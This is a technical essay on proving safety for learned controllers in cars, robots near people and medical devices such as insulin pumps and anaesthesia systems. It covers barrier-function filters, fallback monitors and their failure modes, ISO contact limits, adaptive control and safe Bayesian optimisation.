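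In *VLSA* (2025), Songqiao Hu and colleagues added a barrier-function layer to existing models. On their own simulated benchmark, they reported improvements of about 59 per cent in obstacle avoidance and 17 per cent in task success. The gain in task success suggests that filtering doesn't have to reduce performance, perhaps because a robot that hits an obstacle often fails its task anyway. Lukas Brunke and colleagues used similar filters to enforce rules that depend on what objects are, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop.

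Three papers from 2026 extend these filters. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* covers several segments of a robot arm and obstacles that move, and *VLPSA* aims to protect the robot's whole body. A filter that protects only the gripper could let the elbow hit something. *Your Model Already Knows* guides its filter with the VLA model's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of an image influence its output. This uses what the model has learned about the scene, but it makes the filter less independent of the model it is supposed to correct.

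A barrier-function filter can guarantee only that the robot avoids the obstacles in its description of the scene. If the cameras miss a wine glass, the filter may let the arm knock it over. The benchmark results measure how often robots avoid collisions under test conditions, but they don't bound the collision rate in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that depends entirely on learning. The researchers use a barrier function with access to exact positions as a teacher and train a second network to imitate it from camera images alone. In simulation and on a real robot, this filter increased the share of runs without a collision for several navigation policies. It is easy to deploy because it needs no map or estimate of where obstacles are. But the proof applies only to the teacher, and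 the researchers have not yet trained a filter that transfers to unseen environments. The filter is therefore a useful additional check rather than a proven fallback.

### How a fallback can fail

The monitor may rely on the same faulty perception as the learned controller. If the car's detector misses a pedestrian, the reported distance never falls to 26.3 metres, so the monitor never switches to the fallback. If the detector finds the pedestrian but overestimates the distance by more than the 1.5-metre margin, the monitor may switch too late.

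Faulty perception can also make the fallback dangerous. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the dragging to perception software that misclassified the situation and a planner that pulled over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but here it injured her further.

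The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses one only when both fail, but a false alarm from either sensor also stops the car. If each sensor gives one false alarm in 100 hours, the fleet of a thousand cars, each driven two hours a day, will make about 40 unnecessary emergency stops a day. Requiring both sensors to agree would nearly eliminate these stops, but the car would then fail to brake for any pedestrian that either sensor missed.

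The monitor's computer can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so its guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run correctly. One solution is to run them on a separate computer, which adds cost and weight. Another is to restart the system after a fault, but the machine must then stay safe during the restart. If restarting takes half a second, the car travels another 7.5 metres at 15 m/s, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback that much earlier.

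Sometimes no available command is safe. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car at 15 m/s, the barrier condition with κ = 1 requires a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², more than the road is guaranteed to allow. The optimisation then has no solution, and the software needs a rule for choosing a command. Engineers often let the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty, so that it brakes as hard as it can. This reduces the harm but doesn't restore the guarantee, because the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 10 m/s (36 km/h). A stop is guaranteed only if the car travels at no more than about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) wherever a pedestrian could appear at that distance. Conflicting limits can cause the same problem, for example when a lorry follows so closely that hard braking is also dangerous.

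Other machines have no safe state to fall back to. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a walking robot that cuts its motors falls over. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. In the VISTA tests, the fallback was a turn that the aircraft could safely fly. A car on a motorway could similarly steer to the hard shoulder, but it would have to find the shoulder, check for traffic and control its steering while it slowed down. The more a fallback has to do, the harder it is to prove safe, and eventually it has many of the problems it was supposed to avoid.

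A filter can also intervene so often that the machine cannot do its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched between the learned policy and a safety policy kept a robot from spilling the contents of an open bag, but also kept it from lifting the bag. The paper proposes a filter that makes small corrections earlier instead of switching at the last moment. This filter learns its safety function from data, so it has no proof of safety.

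Proven filters also compromise on smoothness. When the VISTA pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the mix of pilot and backup commands changed. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor, which they suggest correcting with a better backup manoeuvre. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary, as well as to prevent collisions, so it pulls up at the last moment. Such an abrupt intervention is acceptable in a fighter but would be too violent for a city bus.

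Engineers can also train the learned controller with the filter switched on, so that it learns to avoid interventions. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamilton et al., 2022) found that controllers trained this way can come to depend on the filter. A car might approach every pedestrian at full speed, for example, because the filter has always braked for it. Engineers can penalise each intervention during training, but they then have to check how the controller behaves with the filter switched off.

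## Guarantees for robots near people and devices that treat patients

The braking example has so far assumed that the pedestrian stands still, but real pedestrians move. The car needs up to 2.9 seconds to stop from 15 m/s, including the wait for the next command and the brake delay, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.6 metres. To rule out a collision, the car would have to brake for anyone within that distance of its path, which on many streets means everyone on the pavement. Someone running at 3 m/s could come from 8.7 metres away. At 5 m/s the car stops in about 1.2 seconds, and the distance for a walker falls to 2 metres. A guarantee that assumes nothing about pedestrians except their top speed is therefore practical only for a slow car.

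Engineers of self-driving cars can assume that people on the pavement stay there unless they show signs of crossing, but better braking could make that assumption less accurate. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians who know a car will yield have little reason to wait for a gap. People also differ physically. A push that one person hardly notices can injure another, and a dose of insulin that suits one patient can make another lose consciousness. Designers of robots and medical devices have to quantify both these physical differences and the ways people adjust to machines.

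### Keeping a robot at a distance

Factory robots traditionally work behind fences. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors that measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot stops before that person can reach it. The minimum distance S is:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the robot's braking time and d_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

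Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in another 0.3. If it slows steadily, it covers 0.15 metres while braking. With a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, an intrusion allowance of 0.10 metres and a measurement error of 0.05 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.04 m

The person's movement accounts for 0.64 metres of this. ISO 13855, the standard on placing protective equipment, fixes the approach speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). With the higher value, S rises to 1.20 metres. People can move faster than either speed. If someone runs at the robot at 3 m/s and the allowances are used up, they hit it 0.23 seconds after crossing the 1.04-metre line, while it is still moving at almost 0.6 m/s.

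The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. The current edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot workplaces, incorporates most of that specification (ISO, 2025). It puts the separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone claiming compliance must follow.

Robots that keep a metre away from people stop often at a shared workbench, because people and robots work close together there. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute some of these stops to the assumption that people move at a constant speed. Their barrier function uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get while the robot brakes. One of their two versions adjusts the robot's speed and limits how far it leaves its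 planned path, which reduced the average path error by 63 per cent compared with the other. The robot stops less often because the barrier function relies on a more specific prediction, but that prediction can be wrong if the person suddenly changes direction.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Many tasks require a person and a robot to work less than a metre apart. The standards allow contact in these tasks if it is gentle enough. In the 2016 specification, ISO distinguishes contact that can clamp a body part against something from contact in which the body part can recoil. For clamping, ISO sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each body region. The force limits range from 65 newtons on the face to 220 on the thigh, and the pressure limits from 110 newtons per square centimetre on the face to 300 on a fingertip. A robot must meet both limits, because even a small force can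 injure someone if it is applied through a sharp corner. For brief contact without clamping, the limits double, except on the head.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study completed in 2014. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 body points on 100 healthy adults until each person reported the onset of pain. The specification uses the 75th percentile of these pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them were at or below the limit. A robot can therefore comply and still hurt most people slightly. The 2016 text says that the values should change as the field develops.

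Engineers planning a movement need a speed rather than a force. They can treat the body part as a spring with stiffness K and the robot as a moving mass m. The highest force in an impact with energy E is then:

F = √(2KE), with E = ½mv²

For a hand with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, an energy of 0.49 joules gives a peak of about 270 newtons, roughly twice the clamping limit of 140. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, collected energy limits from the final draft of the current standard and from newer injury studies. The table sets them beside the force limits of 2016:

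| Body part | Clamping force, 2016 | Energy, blunt part | Energy, sharp edge, clamped | Energy, sharp edge, free to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |
| Chest | 140 N | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 1.5 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 1.3 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Hand | 140 N | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |

In one test by Thumm and colleagues, the arm struck with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms. At that mass, a blunt gripper is allowed to hit a hand at up to 0.48 m/s. The limit for a sharp edge is 0.42 m/s if the hand can recoil, but only 0.10 m/s if it can't. The standard's draft also had a simple rule that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, the same arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than six times the limit for a sharp edge against a clamped hand and slightly more than the limit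 for a blunt impact to the face. Thumm and colleagues point out that this rule is meant for blunt shapes and fails even for those when the robot is heavy enough. They also cite experiments showing that the draft is wrong to estimate the moving mass as half the mass of the whole robot.

The newer limits have weaknesses too. Results vary widely between studies, and the values for sharp parts assume that human skin resembles the skin of animal dew claws, since nobody can run such tests on volunteers.

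The current standard puts its contact limits in an informative annex, so they are not binding. However, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the company installing the robot must now measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts, which the 2011 edition did not require. The standard covers workplaces closed to the public, where everyone present is a working adult. Its companion part on the robots themselves (ISO, 2025) excludes medical, healthcare, service and consumer robots. A robot that lifts patients in a care home therefore falls outside both the standard and the evidence from healthy adults, although the people it touches are frailer.

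### Checking every movement before the robot makes it

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed software that proves, many times a second, that a robot will obey the separation rule. The software encloses each part of the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and enlarges it to cover everywhere that part could reach before the robot stops. It encloses the robot's planned movement in the same way. It then applies the backup-plan filter from the previous section, so the robot may continue only if it could still stop before its capsules touch the person's.

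In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) combined this shield with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. They simulated a six-joint arm on a workbench where a person was using a wrench. The learned controller chose a new target position every 0.2 seconds. The shield checked the movement every 4 milliseconds, and each check took half a millisecond. The shield's calculations assumed that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s.

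| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets: runs with a dangerous collision | about 20% | none |
| Random targets: runs that reached the target, at the end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the way: runs with a dangerous collision, second half of training | about 25% | none |
| Person in the way: learned to go round the person | No | Yes |

The shield barely reduced performance in the first task, although the unshielded controller learned slightly faster. In the second, the arm could learn only with the shield, because without it the arm kept hitting the person, which ended the practice run. Most of the shielded runs that failed with random targets ran out of time because the person was blocking the target. In about 10 per cent of all runs, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped. The guarantee allows this because it requires only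 that the robot is not moving when they touch.

Given the proof, no dangerous collisions were expected, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. It could not test the proof's assumptions, because the simulated person came from a single motion recording, which the researchers shifted by up to 20 centimetres and started up to a second late. The recording also does not react to the robot, whereas a colleague who has seen the robot stop many times might reach across it.

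In their later work, Thumm and colleagues allow the robot to keep moving during contact if its energy is below the limits in the table. The software works out whether the robot could trap a body part against the table or between its own segments, and applies the stricter limits only then. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and computed how much of its planned path a robot would have covered in the same time under various safety rules:

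| Rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that is provably safe | 59.2% |
| Allow gentle contact, treating all contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Allow gentle contact, separating clamping from free contact | 92.6% |

On a real robot arm, the last rule reached 93.7 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the last-moment stop. The team also drove the arm into a force sensor 100 times, using four tool shapes and matching the stiffness of five body parts, and no blow exceeded its limit. A second test, in which the arm hit a pendulum, is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they infer the robot's energy from how high the pendulum swung, and a pendulum can absorb less energy than the robot had.

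Their proof assumes that people do not move into a painful contact, so the impact speed is at most the robot's speed. If a hand moving at 1.6 m/s meets a gripper coming the other way at the permitted 0.48 m/s, the impact speed is more than four times the gripper's speed alone, and the energy is about 19 times as high. Most of that energy comes from the person's movement, but the impact can still injure them.

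The method also requires the position of every part of the person's body. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, but a factory would need sensors certified for safety. More of these sensors are becoming available. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on one that detects people and objects by sound.

### Robots that fall when switched off

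All these methods end with the robot standing still. A fixed arm can do this without power, but a walking robot would fall. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, call this the fail-passive gap, because machine safety standards assume that removing power makes a machine safe. A humanoid can injure someone by falling on them, or by hitting them while it is powered. According to Yang and colleagues, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that its humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

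Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid to locate the gap. The cell has a light curtain across its open side and certified equipment that sends a stop command by radio. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, two switches then cut the power, and they fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. In the humanoid's cell, balancing software has to bring the robot to a standstill and keep it upright. That software runs on a computer that is not built for safety functions, and nobody has established its failure rate, so the stop system as a whole has no established failure rate either, however reliable the light curtain is.

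The robot also takes longer to stop, between 0.3 and 1 second, partly depending on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but on one foot it must first complete the step, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the whole reaction at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, during which a person walks 1.8 metres. If the radio link takes as long as its watchdog timer permits, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds and the distance 2 metres. These distances don't include any movement by the robot towards the person, and the cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres.

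They interrupted communication 12 times, and each time the robot stopped without falling. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A certifiable humanoid would need a safety-rated computer on board, a known failure rate for its balancing and a standard for stopping under power. Researchers have trained a monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, but Ding and colleagues note that its prediction is only a probability learned from data.

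### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system measures glucose under the skin, typically every five minutes, and a program sets the rate of an insulin pump. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little glucose can cause unconsciousness within hours or less, while too much usually causes harm over years. However, a severe lack of insulin can kill within days.

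The patient's metabolism responds slowly. Injected insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several more. The pump can't take any back, so switching it off does not stop glucose from falling. A safety limit must therefore count the insulin that is still active. In a simplified form:

h = G − sI − 70

G is the current glucose level, I is the active insulin in units, and s is how much one unit lowers glucose. Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, one active unit and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit. Then h is zero, and any more insulin could take the patient below the limit unless they eat. If exercise raises the sensitivity to 75, the active insulin is enough to lower their glucose to 45 mg/dL. The only quick remedy is sugar, so the fallback depends on a person being awake and noticing the alarm.

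Program designers increasingly want to use neural networks to predict glucose, but an accurate network can still be dangerous. Patients take insulin when they eat, so the data contain many doses followed by rising glucose. A network may learn that insulin raises glucose, and a controller that relied on it could respond to low glucose with more insulin. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (2020), Taisa Kushner, Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Marc Breton used bound propagation to check whether more insulin always led to a lower glucose prediction. Networks trained in the standard way on real patients' data predicted well but failed the check. The team then built networks that passed it with little loss of accuracy. Passing the check proves only that the direction of the effect is right, so the predicted size can still be wrong.

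*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (2017), by Xin Chen, Souradeep Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, verified the whole loop of controller and patient, though the controller was not learned. It switches between preset insulin rates as glucose changes. The paper applied reachability analysis to a patient model with up to nine state variables, to verify that glucose stays in a safe range overnight. The controller made a decision every five minutes for 720 minutes, so the computed bounds on the patient's state had to stay tight through 144 decisions. The patient does not eat or exercise at night, which removes the largest disturbances. A proof for a whole day would need to assume limits on meals that people do not keep to in practice.

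### Simulated patients and real ones

Developers test dosing programs on simulated patients before they try them on people. The best-known simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, simulates 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with different values for quantities such as insulin sensitivity. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of such programs. Simulation lets developers rule out bad programs quickly and test situations that would be unethical to create in a person.

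But a limit that holds for all 300 has been shown only for those 300 sets of numbers. Even if they were a random sample of real patients, 300 successes would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program fails for at most 1 per cent of people, which could still be 1,000 of 100,000 users. A real patient may also be unlike any of the 300, and the same patient's insulin sensitivity changes with illness, exercise and hormones. The metabolic model also leaves out other causes of failure. A tube can kink, or someone can sleep on the sensor and make it read low. Some users adapt to the pump by entering meals they have not eaten so that it gives more insulin.

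In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Boris Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin-dosing program, then gave 15 adults 20 supervised hours with each, in random order. Glucose was in the target range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original program. It was below 70 mg/dL for 2.0 and 1.8 per cent of the time, respectively. Given the same inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. A guarantee depends more on the largest difference, which a verifier could in principle bound. The trial included only 300 hours of supervised use of the network, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

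A larger trial of a conventional program gives a better idea of what these devices achieve. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), by Sue Brown and colleagues, compared 112 patients who used the automated system with 56 who used a sensor and a pump without it. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with automation and stayed at about 59 per cent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. One patient in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the pump's infusion set failed.

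Automation clearly helped these patients, but their glucose was still outside the range 29 per cent of the time. Engineers would not accept that failure rate in a guarantee that a car keeps its distance. For insulin, a realistic guarantee would leave the upper limit as a target and put a strict bound on severe lows, under stated assumptions about meals, exercise and the equipment.

### When the measured quantity is a stand-in

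Closed-loop anaesthesia avoids some of these difficulties because the drugs act within minutes and an anaesthetist is present to take over. Its weak point is the measurement. Many systems adjust the flow of the anaesthetic propofol to keep the bispectral index between 40 and 60. This index is a number from 0 to 100 computed from electrical signals on the forehead. In *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2015), Peter Schuller and colleagues gave ten volunteers muscle relaxants without anaesthetic. The index fell as low as 44, within the target range, while the volunteers were fully conscious and unable to move.

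A patient could therefore be awake during surgery even though the controller provably kept the index within its limits. A glucose sensor also makes errors, but a laboratory can bound these errors by comparing the sensor's readings with blood samples. Conformal prediction would need the same kind of comparison to bound the index's errors, but no instrument measures how conscious a paralysed patient actually is.

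## Keeping a guarantee while the system goes on learning

The proofs so far assume that the car's networks never change. For example, the verifier proved that the brake network commands at least 6.1 m/s² at reported distances up to 30 metres, but only for one set of parameters. Further training changes many parameters at once and could lower the command to 5 m/s² at some combination of speed and distance. This would increase the stopping distance on a dry road from 23.3 to 27 metres, which the old proof would not reveal.

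Whether engineers can prove a limit in advance or have to prove it again after each change depends on how the system learns:

| Kind of learning | Example for the car | When engineers can give a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous adaptation | A brake gain that changes at every control step | In advance, if the proof covers every value the gain may take |
| Learning within limits | Trying out brake settings on a test track | In advance, if the assumed limit on the model's error is correct |
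| Periodic updates | A new brake network every month | After each update, except for parts whose proof does not depend on the network |

### Adjusting a controller at every moment

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers describe how the machine should respond to commands, and the controller adjusts its gains until the machine responds that way. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to autopilots of the 1950s. The first update rules simply reduced the current error, which could make the system unstable. From the 1960s, researchers derived the rules from Lyapunov functions instead.

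A version with one state variable shows how this works. Let x be the car's speed and u the commanded acceleration. Dots stand for rates of change:

Car: ẋ = ax + u

Reference model: ẋₘ = −c xₘ + r

Controller: u = θx + r

Update law: θ̇ = −γ e x, with e = x − xₘ

The engineers choose the positive constant c and the command r so that xₘ follows the planned braking. The gain θ should be θ* = −c − a, but they cannot calculate this because they do not know a, which could represent brakes that lose force at high speed. The controller therefore adjusts θ using the speed error e, at a learning rate γ. If the car is too fast, θ falls and the car brakes harder.

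The Lyapunov function adds the squared error in speed to the squared error in the gain:

V = ½e² + (θ − θ*)² / (2γ)

The speed error changes at the rate −ce + (θ − θ*)x. In the rate of change of V, the terms containing the unknown θ* cancel, leaving −ce². V therefore never rises, so both errors stay bounded. If the commands are also bounded, a further step shows that the speed error converges to zero.

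The speed error can still be too large to be safe. If the car starts at the planned speed with a gain that is wrong by Δ, the proof limits the speed error to Δ/√γ. Suppose the brakes are 1.5 m/s² weaker than expected at 15 m/s, so Δ is 0.1 per second. With γ = 0.001 per square metre, the limit is 3.2 m/s, so the car might still be moving at 11 km/h when it should have stopped. With c = 1 per second, a controller that never adapted would be at most 1.7 m/s too fast. Raising γ to 0.1 per square metre lowers the adaptive controller's limit to 0.3 m/s, but the faster learning makes the controller more sensitive to whatever the model leaves out.

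The proof also does not require the gain to reach its correct value. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the gain does so only under persistent excitation, meaning that the signals in the loop vary enough to determine the unknown quantities. A car that has only braked gently may therefore have the wrong gain for an emergency stop.

Other versions of the proof need further assumptions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists three for a common type of controller: engineers must know the machine's delay, an upper limit on the complexity of its model, and whether a larger command raises or lowers the output. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) reports that many authors use terms such as "global asymptotic stability" loosely, so readers also have to check what a paper has proved.

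### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that controllers with such proofs could become unstable when the real machine had dynamics that the model left out. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) simulated Rohrs's example in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The machine responds to commands with a time constant of one second. It also has a faster part, missing from the model, that delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. Engineers could easily leave out such a short delay.

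The command was a small constant plus an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second. At this frequency, the response of the whole machine lags half a cycle behind the command. The machine could not follow the oscillation as the reference model required, so an error remained and the update law kept pushing the gain in the same direction. The ideal gain was −1. Beyond about −17, the delayed corrections reinforce the oscillation and the loop becomes unstable, as happened in the simulation.

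Hussain and colleagues repaired the controller with projection, which slows the update near a chosen limit and keeps the gain from passing it. They set the limit at 16.7 in either direction and proved that all errors then stay bounded. In their simulation, the gain took 23 minutes to drift to the edge of its range, so a 20-minute test would have ended before then. With a slower oscillation, the gain never came near the limit. With a constant command of 10, it reached the edge and left it again in an endless cycle.

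The repair has two weaknesses. Choosing 16.7 required the engineers to know something about the dynamics they had left out. The proven bound is very loose. With the values in the paper, one term alone is at least 20 million times the largest command. The simulated errors were far smaller, but they can't be used to prove safety.

Other repairs include a dead zone, which stops learning whenever a known disturbance could explain the error, and leakage, which keeps pulling the gain back towards a chosen value but usually leaves a small error. Persistent excitation also keeps the errors bounded if it is strong enough compared with the disturbance. Without it, the gain can drift unnoticed during a long quiet period until the machine suddenly oscillates. The oscillation provides new information, the gain recovers, and the cycle can start again. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this bursting. They warn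 that a neural controller is highly prone to it if the machine changes in a way that training did not cover, and they describe a guarantee for this case as an open problem.

Proofs that allow for unmodelled dynamics often tolerate only a small amount of them. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) says that a general solution from 1988 guarantees only "a negligible amount of robustness" because its bounds grow so quickly with the uncertainty. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of machines as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may shrink the unmodelled part by describing the machine better, but it can also lower the threshold. Nobody has yet worked out how these effects balance for a given network.

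### Limiting what learning can change

Engineers can avoid relying on the update law by proving safety for every gain within a fixed range. Suppose the car's learning may change the brake network's command by at most 10 per cent either way. The minimum deceleration of 6.1 m/s² then falls to about 5.5, and the stopping distance rises from 23.3 to 25 metres. The car has 2 metres to spare instead of 3.7, but the guarantee holds even if the gain drifts as it did in Rohrs's example.

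This works because the car's barrier function only requires enough deceleration at every moment. For a machine that has to balance, checking each gain separately is not enough, because some machines are stable at every fixed gain but become unstable when the gain changes. Engineers then need either one Lyapunov function that works for the whole range of gains or a limit on how fast the gain may change.

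### Exploring only where it is safe

Some controllers have to try new settings to find out how well they work. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a well-known method for doing this safely. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe its steps. The engineers provide at least one setting that they know is safe. A Gaussian process, the statistical model used earlier for braking, predicts the results of other settings and puts a limit on its own error. The program allows a new setting x′ only if a setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

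ℓ(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ h

Here ℓ(x) is the lowest result that the error limit allows at x, L is the fastest rate at which the result can change, and h is the lowest acceptable result. The program considers the allowed settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. It tries the one with the most uncertain result, updates the model and repeats.

For example, the engineers may want the car to wait briefly before braking, so that it does not stop for people who step straight back onto the pavement. They test this with a dummy pedestrian and require the car to stop at least 1 metre away. At 15 m/s, each second of waiting uses up 15 metres, so L is 15. When the car brakes at once, they measure a final gap of 5 metres, give or take 0.5, so the true gap could be as small as 4.5 metres. The car may therefore try waiting up to (4.5 − 1)/15 = 0.23 seconds. If they then measure a gap of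 1.6 metres, the true gap could be as small as 1.1 metres, which allows only another 0.007 seconds of waiting, so the search is almost over.

If the limit on the measurement error is wrong, even the first new trial can fail. If the first measurement had been 2 metres too high, the real gap would have been 3 metres, and after waiting 0.23 seconds the car would have hit the dummy.

### When the error limit is wrong

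SafeOpt's proof uses the earlier Gaussian-process bound, in which the multiplier β depends on a smoothness constant. Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. They simulated the effect on one test function, running SafeOpt 10,000 times in each case:

| How they set β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
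|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, smoothness constant too low | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, correct smoothness constant | 0 |

The proven formula should have kept failures below 1 per cent, but more than 13 per cent of the runs failed when the constant was wrong. The exact figures apply only to this function. In a related test with 100 functions, a β of 2 gave false error limits for 27 per cent of the datasets on average, and the share varied greatly between functions.

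Choosing a very large constant is not a good solution either, because it makes the search too cautious, and the program may find no new setting that it can prove safe (*PACSBO*, 2024). In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure that such methods are safe in practice, because engineers cannot derive the constant from what they know about a machine.

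Their alternative, LoSBO, decides what is safe using only L and a limit on the measurement error, as in the waiting example. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a mistake in it can no longer cause an unsafe trial. If both limits are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. L follows from the car's speed when the setting is waiting time, but engineers would find it much harder to get a useful L for the thousands of parameters in a neural network.

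*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the smoothness constant from data, with a statistical guarantee. The method tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, without leaving the safe range. But it collects data only from settings it has already classified as safe, so the data may not reveal a sudden change just outside those settings. Such hardware experiments are also too short to rule out rare failures.

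### Planning with a learned model

Safe Bayesian optimisation usually tests one setting for a whole run. A model predictive controller plans the next few seconds, carries out the first command and then plans again, so it can adjust its commands during a run. Learning-based versions also use new measurements to improve their model of the machine.

In 2013, Anil Aswani and colleagues described a method in which the controller uses a learned model to predict which plan will perform best and a fixed model with a disturbance set to check that the plan is safe. The learned model can be completely wrong without affecting safety, as long as the disturbance set covers the differences between the fixed model and the real machine. Engineers can therefore prove safety before any learning begins.

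The drawback is that the safety limits never improve, however much the machine learns. In 2018 Torsten Koller and colleagues proposed a method that uses a Gaussian process for the safety check as well. Every plan must include a way back to a set of states the engineers already know to be safe. As measurements reduce the uncertainty, the machine can move further from that set. Suppose measurements on one road narrow the range for the car's deceleration from 7 ± 1 m/s² to 7 ± 0.5 m/s². The guaranteed stopping distance then falls from 23.3 to 21.8 metres. But if the car reaches a wet patch, its deceleration may fall outside the narrower range, even though it might have stayed within the original one.

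Juraj Kabzan and colleagues tested learning-based predictive control on a full-size driverless racing car in 2019. As the car drove, the controller used a stored set of 300 data points to correct a simple model of the car, and lap times fell by 10 per cent. The team reported that the car stayed safe, but the test took place on a closed track without pedestrians.

Safe Bayesian optimisation needs no model of the machine's motion and works well for tuning a few settings, such as how long to wait before braking. The basic version checks a grid of possible values, which becomes impractically large when there are many settings. Predictive control can learn how the machine moves across many situations, but it needs a model, a known safe set and a computer fast enough to finish each plan in time.

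Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that safe reinforcement learning methods do not provide systematic assurance over a component's whole life. When a controller learns in simulation and then on the real machine, they require engineers to check that the physical set-up also represents the operating domain accurately and completely. Without this check, a car that finishes its training on an empty, flat track may learn behaviour that fails on a hill.

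### Updating a frozen model

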